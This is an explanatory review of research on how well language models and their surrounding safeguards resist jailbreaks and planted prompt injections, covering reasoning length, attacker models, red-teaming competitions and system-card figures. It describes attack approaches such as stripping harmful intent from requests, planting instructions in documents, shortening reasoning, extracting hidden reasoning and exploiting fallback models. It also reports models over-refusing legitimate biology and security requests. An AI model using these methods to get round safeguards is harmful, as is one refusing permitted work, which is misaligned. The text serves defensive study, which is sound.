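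OpenAI hopes that training models against an attacker model will favor the defender. It has used earlier versions of the attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2. As models become more robust, each new attacker learns from a harder target and then supplies better training data for the next model. During a large training run, attackers kept finding new strategies as the defending models improved, so neither side gained a decisive lead. The developer has one advantage, because it can run the attacker privately and fix the model before release. OpenAI still describes robustness as far from solved.

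### What a better attacker finds

A more capable attacker should do better under either account. It may be better at searching for the target's weakest input, and it may also produce framings that the target can interpret but its safety training never covered. The rise in success with attacker capability is compatible with both accounts, and because these attacks all use ordinary language, it is hard to tell from the prompts which is happening.

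In one *GPT-Red* experiment, a language model tried to get a target to break an instruction from the target's developer. The attacker either made independent attempts or used each reply to improve the next attempt. With the same number of queries, using the replies worked better, and its advantage grew as the number of queries increased. This is what we would expect from a competent search under the worst-case account. The result also supports the suspicion that rewriting attacks did worse than random spelling changes in earlier comparisons because a weak model wrote the rewrites, although this experiment did not test random spelling changes.

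The fall in attack success against more capable targets counts more heavily against the distribution-shift account, or at least its most pessimistic version. If each new ability opened a gap that safety training failed to cover, better models should have become easier to jailbreak, but they generally became harder. Developers may have widened their safety training quickly enough to keep up, which is consistent with the account, but then the protection comes from the training and only correlates with benchmark scores.

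The worst-case account can also explain this result, because 25 attempts by a less capable model are a weak search. On this view, a capability gap measures how long the search takes, and a low success rate at a gap of −2 is no more reassuring than the early failures of text attacks on Vicuna. Weaker attackers should then catch up when they get many more attempts. If their success rate levels off instead, they are probably missing prompts that only a more capable model would write.

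## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to jailbreak?

Longer reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule under attack, such as an order to ignore instructions planted in a document. It does much less to stop a model from answering harmful requests. On newer models the gains have mostly been small, and in some tests attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned more.

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and developers or users can often set how long it reasons. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning uses extra compute on every request, including harmless ones.

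### Attacks on clear rules

Zaremba and colleagues studied o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and only asked the models to reason more. Their plots show reasoning compute on one axis, the attacker's effort on the other, and the attack success rate as color.

Most of the tasks had an unambiguous correct answer. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

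When the marked passage held a many-shot attack, longer prompts succeeded more often, but at any fixed prompt length the success rate tended to zero as reasoning compute grew. The success rate also fell with more reasoning compute when a second model wrote the attacks and learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts, and it reached zero in most versions of the web-page test. We can't compare these results directly with the slopes for adversarial training, because these tests measure the attacker's effort in prompt tokens, queries or planted instructions instead of FLOPs.

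A little reasoning sometimes left the model more vulnerable than almost none. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, the attack's success rate first rose with reasoning compute and then fell, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. Very small models can similarly look safe because they are unable to do what the attacker asks.

The harshest test let the attacker set the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which ordinary users can't do. With no limit on those numbers, a few artificial tokens were enough to succeed nearly every time, though more reasoning still helped on almost every task. Reasoning helped more clearly when the numbers were limited to a normal size, but an attacker with enough artificial tokens still did well against the longest reasoning tested.

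### When the policy is unclear

Whether longer reasoning made models safer on harmful requests depended on the attack. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks worked best. Those responses became steadily safer as the model reasoned for longer. But when a second model could rewrite the request freely, it jailbroke the target within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned.

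This seems to fit the worst-case account, in which longer reasoning helps against fixed attacks but stops helping once the attacker adapts. The mathematics results are evidence against that interpretation, because the same kind of attacker adapted there too and still succeeded less often as reasoning got longer.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity instead. Early on, the attacking model usually tried removing any sign of harmful intent from the request. The target's answer could then comply with OpenAI's policy, while the automated judge still marked it as useful for the original purpose. In one of their examples, the target was asked how people got away with plagiarism in the past. It described copying and uncredited paraphrase in general terms, and the judge scored this as help with wrongdoing. Even human evaluators often disagree about such answers.

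Like wrongly flagged refusals, this kind of mismatch sets a minimum for the measured success rate. If the judge flagged one in ten of the answers that the policy allows, 25 independent attempts per request would appear to succeed on 93% of requests, even if no answer violated the policy.

Measurement error explains only part of the floor. Much of this information has both harmful and harmless uses, so the answer to an innocent version of a question can still give a determined person part of what they wanted. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it doesn't close loopholes, which is up to whoever writes the policy.

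The paper also lists four conditions for reasoning to make a model safer. The model must tell instructions apart from data, a policy must exist, the model must know that policy, and it must apply the policy to inputs unlike those in its training. The paper's experiments concern only the last condition, which is the one that fails according to the distribution-shift account.

### Forty red-teamers

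OpenAI also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They tried to elicit four kinds of content, including extremism and self-harm, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. OpenAI then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Implied chance per attempt | Success of prompts found at other levels |
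|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11.0 | 9% | 36% |
| Second | 16.8 | 6% | 30% |
| Third | 15.6 | 6% | 21% |
| Fourth | 15.9 | 6% | 20% |
| Highest | 22.6 | 4% | 19% |

Expert human judges decided what counted as a violation of OpenAI's policies, so the mismatch between judge and policy should matter less here. Longer reasoning helped, but far less than in the mathematics tests. Attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, which is a modest obstacle for someone willing to spend several hours.

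The figures are also imprecise because there were only 20 successes per level. Each average could easily be off by a fifth, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable and even the difference between the lowest and highest levels is only moderately certain. The last column probably exaggerates the benefit of longer reasoning. The prompts tried on the lowest level all came from higher levels, while those tried on the highest all came from lower ones. If prompts that beat harder targets tend to be stronger, the lowest level was tested with stronger prompts than the highest.

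### Reasoning too little or too long

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found that a prompt designed to make the model reason less made many-shot attacks on o1-mini more successful, with a weaker effect on o1-preview. Developers can watch for this because an unusually short chain of reasoning is easy to flag.

At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases. Some of these chains had fallen into unproductive loops. This doesn't contradict the main result, which came from experiments where the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Here the length varied with the input, and a confusing input could both lengthen the reasoning and make the attack succeed. Studies that correlate reasoning length with safety without setting the length can therefore get the direction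 of the effect wrong.

### Open models on a fixed budget

OpenAI disclosed little about how it varied reasoning, and outsiders couldn't inspect its models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model used up its budget, they cut off its reasoning and asked for a final answer. When a model stopped early, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

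The largest gains were against planted instructions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored about 35% of them with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to prompts that try to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%.

These gains took a lot of compute. The model's failure rate on planted instructions fell from 65% to 25% as its reasoning budget grew 160-fold, so each tenfold increase removed about a third of the remaining failures. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of this size uses about 10^15 FLOPs per answer to generate 16,000 tokens. On a paid service, an attacker who sends harmful requests would pay for much of that compute, but with planted instructions the victim pays.

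Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed with longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues used no specially designed attacks, so this result measures ordinary refusal more than resistance to jailbreaks. They think harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to help. But in the test with planted instructions, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to notice and apply that rule.

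#### If the attacker can read the reasoning

All of these results count only the final answer. Open models show their reasoning, and so do some commercial ones. Wu and colleagues argue that if the reasoning counts as output, a longer chain can only add risk. Let E(L) be the event that at least one harmful token appears in the first L tokens of reasoning. A chain that contains a harmful token after L tokens still contains it after L + 1, so

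P(E(L)) ≤ P(E(L + 1)).

If every token also carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, then

P(E(L)) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L.

The formula is the same as for repeated attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. At a risk of 0.01% per token, a reasoning chain of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing something harmful, and a chain of 16,000 tokens has an 80% chance.

The first inequality holds as long as the longer chain continues the shorter one. The second makes the strong assumption that every step carries at least some minimum risk. Once a model has identified a request as harmful and started writing a refusal, the remaining tokens may carry almost no risk, and the total risk would level off. The argument also counts a single bad token as a failure, which is reasonable for a leaked password but less so for a dangerous procedure that takes a page to explain.

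The measurements fit this argument. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, robustness typically fell by 20% to 40%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions in a web page wants the model to act on them, and gains little if the model only considers them in its reasoning. But a leaked secret or dangerous instructions are just as useful in the reasoning as in the answer.

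Hiding the reasoning removes most, but not all, of this risk. Some models call tools while they reason, so a bad step can do damage before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but about 87% of them when it reasoned for 8,000. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

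### Newer reasoning models

Tests on newer models have found that longer reasoning has much smaller effects than the early work on o1 found. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to plant instructions for AI agents and ran it against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Success on one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
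|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

The effect is in the same direction as in the earlier results, but it is tiny, and on one of the three groups of tasks the single-attempt success rate was highest at high reasoning effort. The choice of model mattered far more. The same attacker jailbroke GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from the same family, in 93.8% of cases within ten attempts.

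The effect may be small because the attack was stronger. This attacker had trained against GPT-5.6-Terra at medium effort, while many of the attacks on o1 used fixed text. The three effort settings may also cover a narrower range of compute than OpenAI's researchers could reach with o1. Ambiguity can't explain the small effect, because the agent either carries out the planted task or it doesn't.

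The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, compares Anthropic's models with reasoning on and off. The attackers again planted instructions for agents. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning, then without it, and the figures exclude Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0%; 17.4% | 7.1%; 6.2% | 31.5%; 17.8% |
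| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 0.3% | 2.3%; 6.0% | 0.9%; 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6%; 0.4% | 0.5%; 0.4% | 3.7%; 4.3% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning more than halved the attack success rate in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. Anthropic doesn't explain the reversal. An automated attacker trained on earlier models produced the coding attacks, while professional red-teamers produced the browser attacks. If the red-teamers developed their attacks against models that were reasoning, those attacks might work best on such models. For Opus 5, the differences are too small to matter.

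Results for jailbreaks are no more encouraging. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, and its attacks' success rate hardly changed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), an attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded more often at low effort than at minimal or high effort, though that test used only 50 requests.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports success rates against GPT-5 of 14% at minimal reasoning effort, 23% at low effort and 0% at medium effort. The 0% is probably misleading, because at medium effort OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts with an error before the model produced any output, which suggests that a separate filter stopped them. Comparing effort levels on a commercial service therefore requires checking that the filters stayed the same.

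In both GPT-5 tests, attacks succeeded more often at low reasoning effort than at minimal effort. This resembles the early rise on o1, where the model needed some reasoning before it could follow the attack. However, two small comparisons using different attacks are weak evidence for a general pattern.

### Is the outcome settled before the reasoning starts?

Longer reasoning might do little to improve refusals because the model's response is mostly determined before it begins to reason. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It used 2,500 harmful prompts written to get past safety training and a larger set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

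A simple classifier trained only on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would eventually refuse or comply. Guessing would give 50%. The first word itself had almost no predictive value.

Many requests are easy to classify from the start, so early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect. In a second, more direct experiment, Ri and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning short at different points and generated eight answers from each cut. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point also changed little.

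Turning on reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. Three of the four models complied more often with both. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, refused both more often. Reasoning mostly made gpt-oss-20b more cautious about all requests, which would have looked like a safety improvement if only harmful requests had been tested.

Reminders to think about safety had a similar effect. A short reminder at the start of the reasoning cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%.

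Wu and colleagues suspected that the refusal rates they found were flat because the requests were too ambiguous for reasoning to resolve. Ri and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that these models barely use their reasoning to decide whether to refuse. If so, better training could help where longer reasoning doesn't. A few passages of reasoning did change the outcome, nearly always in the direction their wording implied, so the models seem able to use their reasoning this way but rarely do. All four models are fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

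### Why attacks through images resist reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that reads images. They used 200 photographs with small pixel changes that other researchers had optimized to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The model mislabeled 46% of them with little reasoning and 39%, or 14 fewer, with the most reasoning in the test.

To explain why reasoning helped so little here, McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that extra computation at inference protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. This kind of defense relies on the model following a rule, such as "ignore the text in this image," while processing corrupted data. If training has made the parts of that data familiar, the model may be able to combine them and apply the rule to an input it has never seen. If the parts are unfamiliar, the model lacks a reliable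 interpretation of the input to reason from, however much computation it uses. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models that are already robust will gain the most from extra computation.

In one demonstration, a model with no adversarial training described an attacked photograph of a coot, a black water bird, as a person swimming. McDonald and colleagues gave descriptions like this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the subject. More reasoning didn't help, because the descriptions had already lost the useful information. When the descriptions came from robust models, Claude did better with little reasoning than o1 had done with the most reasoning.

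#### Three levels of prior robustness

The main experiments used the three related vision-language models from the earlier comparison. One had no adversarial training, one had light adversarial training of its image encoder, and one had adversarial training throughout. McDonald and colleagues attacked each model with a gradient-based search that changed pixels step by step until the model misreported an object's shape, color or texture.

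The defense was an instruction to trust an accurate written description whenever the image conflicted with it. The researchers increased the compute by repeating the description up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed across 12 combinations of image and question. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255 under the larger limit, and by up to 16 under the smaller one.

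| Adversarial training | Larger changes, no defense | Larger changes, five repeats | Smaller changes, no defense | Smaller changes, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Throughout | 25.4 | 63.2 | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Under the larger limit, the defense made the most robust model 2.5 times as hard to attack but barely helped the other two. The hypothesis predicts this difference, which the worst-case account gives no reason to expect.

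Most of the gain came from including the description once, which raised the most robust model's figure from 25.4 to 50.8 steps. The four further repeats added 12.4 steps, a difference that could be chance. The experiment therefore shows clearly that robust models make better use of a defensive instruction, but it is only weak evidence that they make better use of additional compute. The repeats also differ greatly from reasoning, because they only restate a sentence that contains the right answer.

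Smaller pixel changes keep the attacked image closer to the training data, so the hypothesis predicts that the defense should then help less robust models too. McDonald and colleagues count the result as a success because the defense added 8.4 steps to the attack on the lightly trained model under the smaller limit and only 2.5 under the larger one. But the defense multiplied the number of steps by about 1.4 under both limits. The smaller limit made the model harder to attack with or without the defense, so it is unclear whether the defense itself worked any better.

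#### Actual reasoning on attacked images

McDonald and colleagues also asked the three models to think before answering, using the same 200 photographs that o1 had done poorly on. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model with no adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the model with light adversarial training, and from 62% to 73% for the model with adversarial training throughout.

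Only the last two gains met the paper's threshold for statistical significance, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images. The comparison with unaltered images is more persuasive, because reasoning improved the unprotected model's score on them by 12.5 points, about twice its gain on attacked images, while the robust models gained about the same on both. Size did not make up for a lack of robustness, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model with no adversarial training gained only half a point on the attacked images.

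The closest match to o1 was InternVL 3.5, an open model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues lightly adversarially trained the image encoder of one copy and left another copy unchanged. With thousands of reasoning tokens per image, only the adversarially trained copy improved significantly. Its reasoning about an attacked picture of a weevil mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times. The other copy stated that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

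More robust models do not always gain more from reasoning. In further training runs, some versions of the encoder started out more accurate on attacked images but improved less with reasoning, and they had also lost accuracy on ordinary images. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the improvement that reasoning could have added.

#### From pixels to prompts

These experiments fairly test a distribution-shift prediction under worst-case attack, because the attacker searched with gradients and the benefit of the defense still depended on what training had covered. But adversarial training both makes attacked images familiar to the model and directly reduces its worst errors. The test with smaller pixel changes was meant to separate these effects by changing only familiarity, and its result was the least clear.

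How far the findings extend to text depends on whether the attack obscures the information the model needs. Pixel changes alter the object that the model has to recognize, so if they fool the encoder, the model has no reliable evidence to reason from. In most text attacks, the model can still read the original question and the developer's rules alongside the attacker's words. That would explain why longer reasoning helped o1 against artificial tokens even though OpenAI had not trained it adversarially for those tasks. When the original text stays readable, longer reasoning may help even without adversarial training.

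A disguised request is closer to the image case, because the disguise alters what the model has to judge. If a model knows both the encoding and the safety policy, then on McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis, reasoning should help it combine these familiar components and refuse. But they tested only models that read images, and the flat results for jailbreaks of gpt-oss suggest that familiar components are not always enough.

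## What do successive generations of deployed systems show?

Experts now need hours instead of minutes to jailbreak some commercial systems on the subjects that developers guard most closely, such as biological weapons. Progress on other subjects has been uneven. Developers keep model sizes and safety spending mostly secret, so these observations can show that jailbreaking has become harder, but rarely why.

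A commercial service includes more than the trained model. The developer may add classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, give the model standing instructions, send some requests to a different model, or suspend accounts that look abusive. Model robustness is how well the trained model resists attack by itself, and system robustness is how well the whole service resists attack. Either can improve without the other. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where it receives safety instructions, than through the developer interface without them.

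### Nearly two million attacks on agents

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in March and April 2025 in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep other patients' records private. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules at least once on every task.

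The table gives results for eight of the 22 models, from the totals that Gray Swan (2025) published.

| Model | Success per chat | Chats per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.61% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 2.41% | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.58% | 39 |
| o3-mini | 4.23% | 24 |
| o3-mini, with longer reasoning | 4.75% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.89% | 17 |
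| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.49% | 15 |

Breaking the most robust model took a little over four times as many chats per success as breaking the least robust, which is a small obstacle for a persistent attacker. Each of the five top-ranked participants recorded 924 unique breaks. If a unique break means a new pairing of model and task, 968 were possible, so each of these participants achieved about 95% of them.

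Size and reasoning made little difference. Attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-4.5 than against GPT-4o, even though Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as ten times the size. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while o3-mini was slightly less robust when it reasoned for longer.

Across all the models, Zou and colleagues found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, and almost no relation between robustness and release date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses attacks from the competition, calculates that scores on a hard science test account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. A model's developer probably predicted its robustness better, as it did among research models. Anthropic models took four of the top five places, while two Llama models and one Mistral model took the bottom three.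 Seven models remain anonymous, so the pattern may be less clear than it looks.

These rates don't cleanly measure the chance that one attempt succeeds. Participants chose which tasks to attack and got better with practice, so models that joined late, such as OpenAI's o3, faced more experienced attackers. The automated judges also counted some failed attempts as successes. For example, one task required a sales agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, which made the price seem fair, but the judges still counted the attempt as a success.

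Zou and colleagues report that planted instructions succeeded much more often than direct requests, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. Both rates are higher than most of those in the table, so they must be calculated on a different basis.

#### Reusing old attacks

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the competition and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks when given one attack per task, and most did so on nearly all tasks when given ten. All of these attacks had already worked on some model, so the figures show what an attacker can do by reusing a good collection of old attacks without searching for new ones.

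Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A single template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. If Hu and colleagues' reasoning is right, prompts that transfer this widely are evidence of gaps in safety training that developers share.

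A follow-up competition tested only planted instructions. It is the source of the weak correlation with capability described earlier. According to Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks on robust models again transferred to weaker ones, but not the other way around.

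The success rate was 1.47% against the best Claude model in the first competition and 0.5% against the most capable one in the follow-up. Because the tasks and the mix of attacks had changed, the lower figure isn't evidence that the newer model is more robust.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests, and have found one in every system they have tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

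Finding a universal jailbreak can now take much longer. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long.

This is the kind of measurement needed to test the forecast that human red-teamers will fall behind, and so far it agrees with the forecast. But it covers only two systems, possibly from different developers, and the two times include different work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering it. The second system required a new jailbreak. If someone had published that jailbreak, the next attacker might have needed only minutes, until the developer fixed it. Part of the fortyfold increase may therefore reflect how quickly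 developers deal with public jailbreaks.

Progress was much slower outside biology. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. The institute found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological requests than for other harmful ones, so model size can't explain the difference. Developers may have given the model more safety training on biology or added monitoring only for that subject. The institute also suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

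Models with public weights are especially hard to protect, because anyone can cheaply remove their refusal training or switch off the filters around them.

The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defenses. This is plausible, and the unusually robust early Llama models fit it, but nobody can plot the relationship without public figures on spending. A more capable system can be easier to attack if its defenses don't improve too. The institute gives the example of an attacker who writes to the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read. *Jailbroken* warned of this problem in 2023.

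### Classifiers around the model

The improvement on biological requests followed the introduction of new layers of defense, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for forbidden content. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra compute. A revised version increased refusals by only 0.38% and was similarly robust on synthetic tests, but the human testers had attacked the stricter prototype, not this version. Anthropic later reported that this first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to compute and that participants in a bug bounty program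 had found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a successor that uses less compute and refuses fewer harmless requests. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. According to an article from the United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and passes them to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The final decision combines the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more.

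Running the larger classifier on 5.5% of exchanges instead of all of them cuts its compute about 18-fold. The complete system uses one-fortieth as much compute as Anthropic's baseline classifier, so something else must account for part of the reduction. Anthropic says the complete system uses about 1% as much compute as running the model.

The new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the probe flags about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses. The probe has to be this sensitive because attacks it misses never reach the larger classifier.

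Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that draws answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that worked on seven of the eight wouldn't have counted. If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak were the same in every hour, the result would still be compatible with an average of one every 570 hours or so.

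We can't infer a trend from the UK institute's 7 hours and the 1,700 hours, because the attackers, the questions and the standard for success were all different. The 7 hours is also the time taken to find a successful attack, while the 1,700 hours is the length of a search that failed.

### The same model in two systems

Anthropic's most capable recent releases make the distinction between a model and the system built around it unusually clear. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Any difference in how hard they are to jailbreak must therefore come from the safeguards.

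Fable 5's safeguards also stop it from answering some benchmark questions. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

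These rates are consistent with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which is an average over ordinary traffic. Few ordinary users ask about virology, so a system can have a tiny average refusal rate and still turn away most of the biologists who use it. Safeguards can also lower performance outside the subjects they defend. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

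Passing blocked requests to a fallback model can create a new weak point. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo reports, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, so a more robust main model wouldn't have stopped any of them.

Developers can also make a system more robust without retraining the model if they accept more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic is keeping temporarily while it works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in that system, but this does not rule out less serious ones.

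#### Repairs and disputed breaks

A deployed system can change after release, so it is hard to assign a single level of robustness to a generation. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

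That protects well against someone who tries the technique once, but less well against someone who keeps trying. Attackers can also switch to another technique, which the 99% figure doesn't cover.

Deciding whether someone has jailbroken a deployed system can be difficult. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. When a service switches between models, outsiders may be unable to tell which one they have jailbroken.

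### One attempt and 200 attempts

Some system cards report how often attacks succeed after many attempts as well as after one. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, describes tests of agents against planted instructions. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

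Even without safeguards, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the computer-use scenarios, so protection was uneven, as it was when attackers repeatedly sent harmful requests to chat models. The success rates after 200 attempts match 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them. If there were only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made the difference in just three.

#### When the test changes

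Figures from different system cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the June 2026 card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's later card for Opus 5, the coding figures for Opus 4.8 were at least three times as high, so the attacks or the test settings probably changed. Fable 5's 0.41% is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.6% for Opus 5 with reasoning.

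Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In the Opus 5 card, attacks on browser agents succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. Those tests excluded Anthropic's additional safeguards, so the improvement is in the model itself. It could come from size, safety training or both, but Anthropic doesn't disclose enough to separate them.

The corresponding fall in coding is less convincing because the automated attacker had trained on earlier models. Both Gray Swan competitions suggest that attacks developed against weaker models often fail on stronger ones. A new model can therefore look robust mainly because it was tested with outdated attacks.

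#### When newer isn't more robust

Whether a new model looks more or less robust can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for playing down several regressions, including weaker protection against planted instructions, and notes comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Digital Applied's figures, however, show Fable 5 resisting planted instructions better than Opus 4.8 did. Both can be right, because in coding and computer use, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates the new model as more robust than Opus 4.8 but less robust than Mythos Preview, a model from April.

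A new model can also improve against one threat and get worse against another. On every test of planted instructions in its system card, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But when users themselves asked it to carry out malicious tasks as an agent, it refused less often than the other models Anthropic compared. It also helped with legitimate security work most often.

Claude Sonnet 5 changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In both cases, the new model may have become more or less likely to comply overall, without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.
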